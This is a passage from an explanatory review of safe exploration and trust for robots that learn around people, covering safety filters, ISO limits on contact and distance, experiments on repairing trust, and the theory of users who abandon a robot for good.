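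In the other task, the person always stood on the shortest route to the target. The unprotected arm hit them in almost every attempt during the first half of training and in about a quarter during the second half. Each collision ended the attempt, so this arm had few chances to explore the space beyond the person, and it never learned to get past them. The arm with the filter learned to go around them.

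The simulated person was a single motion-capture recording of someone walking to a table and using a wrench. The researchers shifted its position by up to 20 centimetres and its start time by up to a second. The guarantee holds for any movement within the speed limit, because the filter allows for all of it, but the success rates depend on how the person in this recording moved. A real person might have stepped aside for the arm or leaned in to see what it was doing.

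In the 2023 follow-up, Thumm and colleagues checked each proposed action over its full duration before the arm began to move. If the action would probably lead to an emergency stop, the system replaced it with a random verified action or a nearby one. This cut emergency stops from 2.5% of steps to about 0.25%, with little or no loss of performance. The researchers also ran the trained policies on a real arm, but the evidence is a video without measurements.

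### Industrial limits on distance and contact

Thumm and Althoff's filter follows a method from industrial safety called speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot must stop before a person can reach it. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization set out limits for this method in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. The equation for the minimum distance, as *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives it, is

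$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

S_h is how far the person can move while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot travels before it begins to brake, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C is how far a hand or arm can get past the sensor before the sensor detects it. The last two terms allow for errors in locating the person and the robot.

Suppose the person moves at 2 metres per second and the robot at 0.5, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 to stop. In that time the person can cover 80 centimetres and the robot about 12. With 10 centimetres for C and 6 for measurement errors, the robot has to begin stopping when the person is 1.1 metres away. Under this rule, it could not hand a mug to a seated person unless they leaned far forward.

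For tasks that need closer contact, the specification has a second method, power and force limiting, which permits contact below limits of force and pressure that vary by body part. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German statutory accident insurers (DGUV), explains that the limits derive partly from injury data and partly from a University of Mainz study that mapped where pressure from a small plunger becomes painful. Separate limits apply to transient contact, in which the robot bumps a body part that can recoil, and quasi-static contact, in which it traps the body part against something.

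A simple spring model shows how much that difference matters. If an arm with a moving mass m_r strikes a body part with mass m_h, the highest speed that keeps the force below F is

$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}},\qquad \frac{1}{\mu}=\frac{1}{m_h}+\frac{1}{m_r}$$

where k is the stiffness of the tissue. Take a force limit of 200 newtons, a 10-kilogram arm, a 0.6-kilogram hand and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre. If the hand is free to recoil, the arm may move at almost 1 metre per second. If the hand is resting against a table and cannot recoil, the whole mass of the arm counts and the limit drops to about 0.23 metres per second. A learning robot would therefore need to know what is behind the hand as well as where the hand is.

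The specification was still in force in mid-2026, when ISO's catalogue entry, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), listed it as published with a revision pending. The national standards body DIN records in *Collaborative Safety* that work on a successor for the contact thresholds began in June 2025. By then, most of the requirements had moved into a full standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second edition of ISO 10218-2. Anyone who claims to follow that standard must comply with its annex on separation distance, but its annex on contact limits is only guidance. Thumm and Althoff designed their filter around a 2021 draft of the companion standard, ISO 10218-1, so their guarantee does not prove compliance with the 2025 editions.

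The 2025 edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". Only a complete application can be collaborative, and ISO counts the task program as part of the application. Learning changes that program, which raises the legal question of how long an approval remains valid.

Few of the robots that have learned from ordinary users fall under these rules. The standard covers workplaces that are closed to the public and where everyone is a working adult. It excludes service robots, household products and healthcare, so it does not apply to the cafeteria greeter, the mall guide or the robots that taught children. ISO suggests that the principles in the older specification can be useful elsewhere, but limits set for adult factory workers may not suit a child or someone with fragile skin.

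### Tasks that require contact

*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2023) builds both industrial methods into eight simulated tasks for comparing learning algorithms. In six of the tasks, the robot stops before contact. Stopping would prevent it from finishing the two handover tasks, so in those the filter slows the robot to 5 millimetres per second before it can touch the person. The researchers consider contact at this speed painless, but the robot would need ten seconds to move 5 centimetres.

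Thumm and colleagues trained robots on six of the tasks. The robots learned to reach a target and to pick up and place an object, and the best method succeeded at picking and placing almost every time. They did less well at lifting an object together with the person and at handing an object over, and they failed to learn to take an object from the person or to stack objects with them. The researchers attribute these failures to the difficulty of the manipulation and of the person's movements. They did not train the same robots without the filter, so the results cannot show how much the filter contributed.

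These tasks again use recordings of people, between 8 and 15 for each task. When a recorded person has to wait for the robot, the simulator moves the recording slightly back and forth so that the person does not freeze. In the lifting task, a robot trained on seven recordings did only slightly worse with two new ones. That is encouraging, but all nine recordings show people doing the same job, and none of them flinch or lose patience.

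### Learning how a person reacts

A robot that predicts people well needs smaller safety margins, so exploration can eventually give it more freedom to move. In *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, Pandya and Liu (2022) examined whether a robot can safely gather the information it needs. They simulated a person who walked towards a goal and veered away from the robot, more strongly the closer the robot came.

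Their filter uses a number that rises as the robot gets closer to the person or approaches faster:

$$\phi = d_{min}^2 + \rho - d^2 - k\,\dot d$$

Here d is the distance between the robot and the person, $\dot d$ is the rate at which it grows, d_min is the smallest distance allowed, ρ is a margin, and k is the weight given to the speed of approach. Suppose d_min is 1 metre, ρ is 0.2 and k is 0.5. At a steady distance of 1.5 metres, φ is −1.05 and the robot may take any action. If the robot is closing in at 2.5 metres per second from the same distance, φ is 0.2. Once φ reaches zero, the robot may take only actions that have at least a 99.7% probability of reducing φ, and the filter picks the one closest to the robot's original choice. The margin ρ grows with the robot's uncertainty about the person.

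Pandya and Liu compared a robot that headed for its own goal with one that sought out situations where it was unsure of the person's behaviour and one that avoided such situations. When the robot did not know how the person would react to it, the safety filter intervened 6.3 times per 100 steps with the goal-directed robot, 19.7 times with the one that sought uncertainty, and 0.9 times with the one that avoided it. The robot that sought uncertainty ended up with the best model of the person. The one that avoided it kept away from the person, so it predicted their next steps easily but learned little about how they would react to a robot nearby. When the only uncertainty was about how the person moved regardless of the robot, all three did about equally well.

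The filter made the learned model worse when the person reacted to the robot only at very close range, because the useful observations were then at distances the filter didn't allow. When the researchers made the person react from further away, the filter had no significant effect on what the robot learned. How much the filter impairs learning therefore depends on whether the robot can get the observations it needs from outside the safety limit.

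The 99.7% condition applies at each moment, so it gives a weaker guarantee over a whole session. If each of the 19.7 interventions carried the full 0.3% risk, the person would move outside the predicted range at least once in about 6% of interactions, though this need not cause a collision. The condition also assumes that the robot has estimated its own uncertainty correctly, which is much easier with a simulated person whose behaviour follows an equation.

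### Where filters fall short

Filters nearly solve the problem for an arm that reaches around a person at a well-equipped workbench, because a robot with a good filter can explore freely without injuring anyone. Thumm and Althoff's results are good evidence that a robot can learn such a task without dangerous trials. This conclusion is weaker the more conditions differ from that workbench.

One condition is good sensing. Thumm and Althoff assume that the robot can locate every joint of the person's body, for instance with a motion-capture system, which few kitchens have. Their method also works with simpler sensors such as light curtains, but the robot arm then has to keep further away from people. It also has to keep further away when objects block the view. For the navigation game, Thumm and colleagues gave the filter the exact position of every obstacle because allowing for hidden ones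 would have made it more restrictive. Some newer systems, including the one in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, use neural networks to locate people. This can let a robot work faster, but the filter will not protect a person's arm if the network fails to detect it.

The bound on human movement can also be too low. A person's arm moves much faster than 2 metres per second when they throw, punch, or trip and try to catch themselves. A higher bound would cover these movements but make the robot stop more often for people moving normally.

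Stopping may also be unsafe in close physical work. A robot that freezes while helping someone out of a bath may let them fall, and one that freezes while pressing on a trapped hand keeps pressing. The navigation game had a similar problem. A button could change from right to wrong while the robot was touching it, so the robot could not stay safe by standing still, and the researchers left the buttons out of the filter. A filter also protects people only from the dangers its designers included. One that checks only the position of an arm will not detect that a mug of hot coffee is about to tip.

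A robot can stay within its safety limits and still behave badly. It can swing a mug towards someone's face and stop just short, or block their way all morning. It can also satisfy every limit by never handing over the mug. Emergency stops are most frequent early in training, when the robot has learned least. In the 2023 experiments, they took up as much as 7.5% of steps in that period, three times the later rate. The first people to work with such a robot would be unhurt, but they would see it at its most abrupt, and some might not want to continue.

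## Whether lost trust in a robot returns

A person who has watched a robot arm lurch and freeze beside them may trust it less, even if they were never in danger. If later successes restore that trust, a learning robot's early mistakes reduce it only temporarily. Otherwise, people may stop using the robot before it learns to perform well. Experiments seem to support both possibilities, partly because researchers measured different things and partly because their robots responded differently after failing.

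### What the experiments measured

Trust here still means a willingness to rely on the robot, but many studies measure one of three related quantities instead:

- Perceived reliability is a person's estimate of how likely the robot is to succeed at its task.
- Trustworthiness is a person's judgement of the robot's qualities. Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, divides it into ability, integrity (honesty and keeping to principles) and benevolence (acting without selfish motives).
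- Reliance is what the person actually does, such as sending the robot on an errand instead of going themselves.

How much people trust a robot can differ from how much they rely on it. Someone may believe that a robot succeeds nine times in ten and still not let it carry hot soup past a baby. A nurse may distrust a robot but rely on it because no colleague is free.

Different failures also damage different parts of trust. *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, found that failures of competence affected trust in the robot's performance, while failures of integrity did more damage to moral trust. A robot that is still learning fails mostly in competence, but the people it works with may see a failure of integrity, particularly if nobody has told them that it sometimes tries uncertain actions on purpose.

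### Three claims about lost trust

Early failures damage trust permanently only if nothing can restore it. Discussions of robot failure often confuse that claim with two weaker ones: that trust falls faster than it rises, and that apologies do not restore it. Trust can recover fully even if it rises more slowly than it fell, and a robot whose apologies do not work may still regain trust by doing its job.

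There is direct evidence that trust falls faster than it rises. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on physical collaboration in which trust rose gradually while the robot did well and dropped by a larger amount after each mistake. A simple model shows what this asymmetry implies for recovery.

### A model of how trust falls and recovers

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a running tally of what a person has seen a robot do. They define it as a person's attitude that the robot will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain, which is closer to perceived reliability than to willingness. The model predicts trust as

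$$\text{trust} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. The starting values of a and b represent the person's trust before the first meeting. Trust follows a beta distribution, a probability curve over the values from 0 to 1, and the ratio is the mean of that curve. The model is Bayesian because each new result updates an existing belief. The belief moves less as evidence builds up.

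Suppose a person starts with a = 4 and b = 2, so that their trust is 0.67. A success adds 1 to a, and a failure adds 3 to b. If the robot fails once and then succeeds six times, trust changes as follows:

$$\frac{4}{4+2}=0.67\quad\xrightarrow{\text{one failure}}\quad\frac{4}{4+5}=0.44\quad\xrightarrow{\text{six successes}}\quad\frac{10}{10+5}=0.67$$

The failure takes away 0.22 at once, and the first success afterwards gives back only about 0.06. Recovery is slow but complete.

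A failure can lower trust more than a success raises it, even when a person weighs both equally. If a failure added only 1 to b, a success would raise trust from 0.67 to 0.71 and a failure would lower it to 0.57, a change twice as large. This is because someone who already expects success learns little from seeing another one. Experiments that start with high trust will therefore tend to show a larger effect from failures, even if participants weigh both equally. However, Guo and Yang report that most people in their data also gave failures more weight.

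If the robot keeps the same success rate r, trust eventually settles at

$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s+(1-r)\,w_f}$$

where w_s is the amount added for a success and w_f the amount added for a failure. With the weights in the example, a robot that succeeds 70% of the time ends up with trust of 0.44, and one that succeeds 90% of the time with 0.75. Only a robot that succeeds at least six times in seven can hold trust at 0.67 in the long run.

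The longer a learning robot performs poorly, the longer it takes to regain a person's trust. Suppose it succeeds 70% of the time at first. After ten interactions, the person's trust is 0.50, and eleven successes in a row would bring it back to 0.67. After a hundred interactions, trust is slightly lower, at 0.45, but the robot would need 110 successes in a row, because the person would have many more failures to weigh against each new success. If the robot had improved to a 95% success rate, recovery would take about 170 interactions, because it would still fail occasionally.

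Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who flew four simulated drones while checking the drones' camera images for threats. The drones' threat alerts were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and each person reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The model predicted each person's trust from the drones' performance, the person's own early reports and the other 38 people's data. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, significantly lower than that of earlier models. Guo and Yang also found three patterns of trust, which they called the Bayesian decision maker, the oscillator and the disbeliever, so a single curve doesn't describe everyone.

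The model is good evidence about how trust changes when failures are frequent and minor. It cannot show whether some losses of trust are permanent, because in the model enough successes always restore trust, however low it falls. The model also assumes that the person keeps watching the robot and that the robot's reliability stays the same. Neither assumption is safe for a robot that learns with its users.

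### Three errors in a virtual warehouse

The best-known evidence for lasting loss of trust comes from an experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, usually called "Three Strikes". In it, 240 people each worked with a robot that made three mistakes. After each mistake, the robot attempted trust repair, which means anything a robot says or does after a failure to restore trust. It apologised, denied responsibility, explained the error or promised to do better. After the third mistake, none of the four strategies had fully repaired the robot's trustworthiness, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's press release *Robot* (2023).

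In the experiment, a person and a robot processed ten boxes in a virtual warehouse. The robot picked a box and the person checked its serial number against a display. When the robot picked the wrong box, the pair lost time and could score fewer points. In a summary narrower than the press release, Esterwood reported that the strategies never fully repaired perceptions of the robot's ability or integrity. Denials were consistently the least effective, while apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well.

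The experiment doesn't establish Esterwood's warning, in the press release, that robots which have not mastered a new task before trying to repair trust may lose it "in a way that can not be recovered". The robot made three errors in ten boxes. With the numbers in the worked example, three failures and seven successes take trust from 0.67 to 0.50, and the robot would need eleven more successes to restore it. So even a model in which no loss is permanent predicts that trust won't fully recover within the ten boxes. Webb and colleagues similarly note that the robot kept making mistakes and may not have had time to repair trust before the next one.

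Esterwood also acknowledges that the experiment measured trustworthiness only once, so it can't show whether the third error did more damage than the first, or whether people's opinion of the robot was already rising again when the task ended. He describes a further experiment that measured trust after each of three errors, in which the repairs made a significant difference only after the second. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people become steadily less forgiving with each failure.

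The evidence that verbal repair has little effect is much stronger. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, describes a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert that combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants. They compared trust after an attempted repair with trust after a failure the robot did not try to repair. Repair raised trust by a statistically significant amount, but Esterwood calls the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations worked best.

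This comparison shows how much the repairs added but not whether trust came back. The difference between the groups would be small if people in both regained their trust because the robot went on to do well, and equally small if nobody in either group regained any.

A robot that learns by exploring cannot honestly promise that a mistake won't happen again, because its next uncertain action may well produce another. This makes promises particularly risky for it. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which trust dropped more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after it failed following a simpler attempt to repair trust.

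### Betting on the next attempt

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, tested what happens when a robot fails, says nothing about it, and then succeeds. In an online study, 326 people watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the bin. Before each of three videos, participants bet $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers scored perceived reliability from −5 to 5 by counting the confidence rating as positive if the person bet on the robot and negative if they bet on the coin.

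The first video showed a failure, a failure followed at once by a success, or just a success. Among the people who saw only a failure, the average score changed by very different amounts:

| What the robot did | Change in perceived reliability |
|---|---|
| Failed to open its gripper and pushed the bottle | −3.40 |
| Froze above the bottle for 15 seconds | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
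| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 |

Fumbling the right task seems to have looked worse than smoothly doing the wrong one, but the evidence is only suggestive. The difference narrowly missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance, with a corrected p-value of 0.068 against 0.05. The thermos result also has a simple explanation, since 42% of the people who saw that error thought the robot had succeeded. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for robots that learn their movements by trial and error, because their early attempts are more likely to be fumbles than confident handling of the wrong object. Wrong choices can do a different kind of damage, though, as some people who saw the marker go into the mug thought the robot was disobeying rather than incapable.

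All participants then watched two videos of the robot succeeding. Afterwards, average perceived reliability in every group was higher than before the first video, and 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. When one video showed both a failure and a success, the failure had no detectable effect.

This is strong evidence that people can quickly regain a belief in a robot's competence without an apology, but not that they regained all their trust. After the two successes, people who had first seen only a failure averaged 3.88, compared with 4.58 for everyone else. Violette and colleagues treat this as a remaining gap. But everyone else had seen three successes by then and the failure group only two, so the gap could come from the failure, the missing success, or both.

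The baseline was also low. Participants made their first bet before they had seen the robot do anything, so returning to baseline only meant trusting the robot as much as they had before seeing it work. Someone who has used a robot happily for a year has more trust to lose. Finally, participants could lose at most $2 on a bet, and a person may readily risk that much on a robot arm that they would not want near their face.

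### Apologies, explanations and second chances

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) studied people in the same room as the robot. Thirty university students built a small wall of foam bricks while a four-legged robot fetched bricks for them. The robot first succeeded and showed a happy face on a screen. The researchers then made it fail, and it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. In a second task, the robot counted the remaining bricks and went through the same sequence.

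The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 at each stage.

| Stage | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |

Average trust before anyone had worked with the robot was 65.3. In the delivery task, the apology restored 44% of the trust lost after the failure, bringing average trust back to about that starting level. In the counting task, the apology restored 38%. A short pause for reflection had little effect.

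Every student received the apology, so nobody knows how much trust would have recovered without one. Some of the rise may also reflect the students' reaction to a sad robot more than a new view of its abilities, since an apology can make people like a robot again without convincing them that it will bring the right brick. In the delivery task, ratings of the robot's warmth rose to the high 70s after the apology, while ratings of its competence fell to the low 50s after the failure and recovered only to the low 60s. The largest drop, from 86 to 41, was in ratings of whether the robot met the needs of the task.

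The robot's success in its second task partly tests whether a new success helps restore trust. If the first failure had done lasting damage, trust should have been clearly lower after this success than after the earlier one. The averages of 76.5 and 74.2 are close, which suggests that trust recovered. However, the researchers varied the order of the tasks, so each average mixes students who had already seen a failure with students who had not, and the comparison does not measure recovery cleanly.

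Webb and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of words from the effect of good behaviour. In their computer game, 38 people searched a burning building with a robot teammate that helped them put out the larger fires. Halfway through, the robot refused a request for help. It told half the players only that it was busy and the other half that it had to help someone evacuate first. After 30 seconds it was available again, and the game went on the same way for both groups.

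The explanation barely reduced the initial loss of trust. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust fell from 7.95 to 4.74 with an explanation and from 8.11 to 4.26 without one. By the end of the game, renewed cooperation had restored nearly all of the lost trust among players who had heard the explanation (to 7.89), but only about half among the rest (to 6.21).

The results of a longer questionnaire, which the players filled in before and after the game, are less clear. Trust fell by 5.8 points out of 100 with the explanation and by 6.4 without it. Only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the two are so similar that they provide little evidence that the explanation made a difference. The explanation was also unusually good, because it revealed that the robot had been doing something more important than what the player wanted, so there had been no real failure. A robot that drops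 a mug while trying out a new grip could not give an explanation like that.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) looked at what people did as well as what they said. In an online hospital simulation, 16 people each decided 60 times whether to let a robot deliver medicine by itself or to steer it by hand. The robot succeeded in 75% of the deliveries it made by itself. After a failure, it gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial.

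The researchers fitted a model in which a person's trust is either high or low and affects what they choose to do. A person with high trust always let the robot make easy deliveries alone, while one with low trust did so about half the time. For a person with low trust, the model gives the following chances of moving to high trust:

- 21% after a successful delivery
- 10% after a failure with a long explanation
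- 4% after a failure with an apology and a promise
- 0% after a failure with a short explanation or a denial
- 0% after steering the robot by hand

At 21% per success, a person would need about five successful deliveries on average to regain high trust. Success restored high trust more often than any statement did, but the comparison slightly understates the statements' effect because their figures also include the effect of another failure. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 16 people.

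Denials did best at preventing a loss of trust in this study. After a failure and a denial, a person with high trust kept it 88% of the time, compared with 67% after an apology and a promise. In "Three Strikes", denials had done worst. One likely reason is that the warehouse workers could check the serial number and see that the robot was wrong, while the hospital participants could not check whether it had received the wrong room number. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault, because it would be deceptive.

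### How the findings fit together

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once the studies are sorted by what they measured and what happened after the failure.

| Experiment | What it measured | What followed a failure | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three Strikes" | Trustworthiness | A verbal repair, and more errors | Virtual warehouse |
| Violette and colleagues | Perceived reliability, from bets | Two successes and no repair | Online videos |
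| Naderi and colleagues | Trust, from ratings | An apology | Laboratory with a real robot |
| Webb and colleagues | Trust, from ratings | Renewed help, with or without an explanation | Computer game |
| Mangalindan and colleagues | Reliance, from choices | A verbal repair, then further deliveries | Online simulation |

Verbal repair and renewed success are different treatments, so one can work better than the other without contradiction. A person learns little from an apology about whether the robot's next attempt will succeed, but can see the result of another attempt directly. This fits an older meta-analysis of 69 studies with 7,769 participants, cited in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), in which the robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust.

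An explanation or apology may still help at the right moment. A good explanation can stop a person from drawing the wrong conclusion from a failure, as in the firefighting game, and an apology might persuade someone to let the robot try again. The robot's later successes could then rebuild trust, but an experiment that measures trust straight after the apology would miss this effect.

The settings of these studies limit what they can show. In most of them, people watched or steered a robot on a screen for an hour or less, and the worst outcome was a lower score or the loss of a few dollars. Naderi and colleagues used a real robot, but their sessions lasted at most two hours and a failure meant a missing foam brick. The next experiments may have similar limits. Kim, Cha and Jo plan to compare humorous and ordinary apologies after minor and serious errors, again online and in the same virtual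 warehouse (*Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, 2026).

Low stakes probably make recovery look easier than it would be at home or at work. A person who loses $2 on a bet has little reason to keep distrusting the robot, but someone whom a robot has scalded with coffee may never let it near them again, even if it has carried many mugs safely since. None of the experiments in the table tested a failure that hurt or badly frightened anyone. Short studies, however, could make recovery look harder than it is, because they end before the robot can build up a good record.

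Participants also had little chance to avoid the robot. Violette and colleagues showed everyone the two successes, whichever way they had bet, and the players in the burning building needed the robot for the larger fires. Only the hospital participants could refuse the robot's help entirely on any given delivery, and there the model showed no recovery in trust after people took manual control. When people can permanently stop using a robot, they may never see the successes that could restore their trust.

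### Relying on a robot that has just failed

Lost trust does not always show in people's behavior. In an evacuation experiment by Robinette and colleagues, which Naderi and colleagues cite as a case of overtrust, all 26 participants followed a guide robot during a staged emergency, even though half of them had seen the same robot guide badly a few minutes earlier.

The experiment shows that a robot's failure need not reduce people's reliance on it, but leaves open what happened to their trust. People in an emergency have little time to think and may follow any guide that seems to know the way, even one they doubt. Researchers who measured only reliance might therefore miss any damage the earlier failure had done to trust. However, Naderi and colleagues also mention research in which faulty navigation did make people less willing to follow a robot's guidance.

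Overtrust can appear in calmer settings too. In the hospital simulation, a robot delivery earned 50 points if it succeeded and lost 100 if it failed, while steering by hand earned a certain 30. At a 75% success rate, letting the robot work alone brought in an average of

$$0.75\times 50-0.25\times 100=12.5$$

points, less than half as much. The robot would have needed to succeed about 87% of the time to be worth relying on. Steering by hand took effort, so some people may have been happy to give up the points. But as far as the score was concerned, the people with low trust were right, and restoring their trust would have made them worse off.

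Trust is a complicated goal for a learning robot because low trust is accurate while the robot is still unreliable. A person is sensible to keep their distance from an arm that is trying out new movements, and a successful apology at that stage could encourage them to rely on the robot too early. Regaining trust is useful after the robot has improved, when the person's trust rises to match what it can now do.

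### Failures by a robot that is still learning

When people keep using a robot after minor failures, the evidence fits slow recovery of trust much better than permanent loss. "Three Strikes" shows incomplete recovery after three errors in ten attempts, but the robot had no long run of successes afterwards. When researchers did let the robot do well again, trust or perceived reliability rose, sometimes to its earlier level. These experiments provide no direct evidence about whether trust recovers from serious failures or from losses that build up over months.

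They also provide little evidence about robots that learn online, because none of the robots in the table was learning. Researchers chose the failures or set a fixed failure rate. In the betting study, a human operator controlled the robot arm without the participants' knowledge.

Unlike scripted errors, a learning robot's errors come mostly early, which could make lost trust easier or harder to recover. In Guo and Yang's model, the order of events makes no difference, so ten failures in the first week do as much lasting damage as ten in the last. But Violette and colleagues point to research showing that people give more weight to a robot's recent performance. If that holds for learning robots, people may forgive a bad start once they see the robot improve.

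Exploration makes a robot erratic. A robot that has handed over a mug perfectly for three days may try a strange new angle on the fourth because it hasn't tested that angle enough. To the person reaching for the mug, the robot can seem to have become worse at the task, and its later successes may then reassure them less than a consistent robot's would. Telling people that the robot is experimenting might help, or it might make them unwilling to take part.

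A direct test would compare a learning robot with one that makes the same number of errors on a fixed schedule, and measure trust and reliance over several weeks. Until someone runs such a test, the recovery of trust seen after scripted failures is only indirect evidence that people would forgive a learning robot.

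## Learning when a dissatisfied person may leave for good

Trust can recover only while a person keeps using the robot, and someone with a robot at home can switch it off and put it away. In the example based on Guo and Yang's model, six successes made up for one failure, but a person who has stopped using the robot will never see those successes. The loss of trust then becomes permanent, even if the failure was minor and the robot later improves.

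### Mistakes that the robot cannot undo

A model of human-robot interaction can represent a user who has stopped using the robot for good as an absorbing state, which is a state the system never leaves. In that state, the robot receives no reward and collects no data. Suppose a robot normally receives a reward of 0.6 for every handover and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The robot loses 0.6 when the person forgives a failed handover, but 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 when the failure makes them leave.

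Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) explain in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most guarantees about exploration assume ergodicity, which means that from any state some policy eventually leads to any other. In an ergodic environment, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", so an algorithm can favour the states it has visited least. A model helicopter that is learning to fly breaks this assumption because it cannot recover from a crash by itself. The assumption also fails when a person can leave for good, because the robot then has no way to bring them back, so these guarantees do not apply.

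Moldovan and Abbeel propose exploring only in ways that keep a return possible. If the robot stops at any time T, it must be able to get back to its home state $s_0$ with at least a chosen probability δ:

$$\Pr\left(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } S_T \text{ by following } \pi_r\right)\ \ge\ \delta$$

Here $S_T$ is the state at time T and $\pi_r$ is a return policy. The probability accounts for both chance and the robot's uncertainty about how its environment works. A way back is not enough if the robot can't identify it. Suppose an annoyed person will forgive the robot either only if it apologises or only if it leaves them alone, and the robot cannot tell which. If the wrong choice would make the person leave, the robot should not have risked annoying them.

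Safety in this sense is a property of a whole policy rather than of single actions. A person may forgive one late handover but not ten, and no list of permitted actions can express that limit.

Deciding whether a policy of this kind exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check but rules out some safe exploration. Even this condition requires solving a large optimisation problem at every step, which *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes as demanding even for small state spaces. A more basic obstacle with people is that the method needs some prior idea of how to return from each state, and a robot knows little about how to win back someone it has just met.

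*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general result about such traps. It concerns agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning that they eventually do as well as is still possible from their current situation. This is a weak requirement, because even an agent in a trap meets it if no other policy would do better there. Yet for any given event, such an agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or become unable to cause it. If the event is a person leaving for good, a robot that meets this requirement will either drive the person away or lose the ability to do so.

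In the proof, the agent can never rule out that trying a sequence of actions once more will bring the highest reward for ever. If it stopped trying a sequence, it would be ignoring that possibility, so it keeps trying them all. If one sequence has at least a 1% chance of driving the person away each time, the chance that the person is still there after 500 tries is below 0.7%. The theorem assumes that the real environment does not already offer almost the highest reward for ever, because an agent receiving that reward could stop exploring.

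This result means that no robot can be guaranteed both to find the best behaviour in every possible environment and to keep a person who is free to leave. It assumes an unlimited future and an agent that will try anything, so it does not imply that a robot with six ways of speaking will lose its users.

A robot that weighs the expected benefits and drawbacks of exploring may reasonably stop before it has found the best action. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. At the start, trying the second action once is worthwhile because doing so has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for not trying it. If it gives no reward when tried at step 100, the probability that it ever will falls to about 1%, and further tries are not worth the reward they give up.

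### A case in which exploration never pays

*Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) describes a situation in which the best policy does not explore at all. In one of its examples, a company sends newsletters, and each extra email has value until the reader unsubscribes. A robot faces a similar choice if faster handovers save time but a handover that is too fast makes the person stop using the robot for good.

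Each user has a fixed tolerance θ that is hidden from the system. At each step, the system chooses an action x. If x is within the user's tolerance, the system receives a reward r(x). If not, it receives nothing and the user leaves for good. The system is given the reward function r and the distribution F of tolerances in the population.

Suppose a user's tolerance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and action x earns a reward of x. A new user tolerates x with probability 1 − x, so using x at every step earns an average of x(1 − x) per step. The best constant action is 0.5, which earns an average of 0.25 per step.

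Once a user has stayed at 0.5, their tolerance must lie between 0.5 and 1. Four in five of these users would also tolerate 0.6, so it may seem worth trying. But 0.6 is worth only

$$0.6\times 0.8 = 0.48$$

per later step, compared with a certain 0.5. A bigger jump is worse still, since 0.8 is worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

Starting low and working up doesn't help either. Suppose the system uses 0.3 for the first step and 0.5 from then on. Users with a tolerance below 0.3 still leave at once. Those between 0.3 and 0.5 leave one step later. Everyone else gives the system 0.3 at the first step, though they would have accepted 0.5. The average for that step falls from 0.25 to 0.21, and the later steps are unchanged.

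The example agrees with Johari and Schmit's general theorem that if r(x)(1 − F(x)) has a single highest point, it is optimal to take the action x at that point at every step. The discount factor makes no difference, which is surprising because learning about someone is usually worth more the longer they stay. But the system learns that it has gone too far only when the user leaves, and by then it cannot use the information.

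The best policy in this example still loses half of all users at the first step. It is optimal because the objective counts only the reward the system collects, and the reward from users who stay makes up for the loss of those who leave. This may be acceptable for a newsletter, but not for a robot that helps people out of bed. With γ = 0.9, a user who stays at a constant action of 0.5 yields a total discounted reward of 5. If the objective also subtracts 5 for each departure, the best constant action falls to 0.25 and a quarter of users leave.

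The theorem also assumes that tolerance never changes. If it varies from day to day, every interaction carries a new risk. Johari and Schmit show that when each step brings a fresh, independent tolerance, a constant action is again optimal, but it is now the one that maximises

$$\frac{r(x)\,(1-F(x))}{1-\gamma\,(1-F(x))}$$

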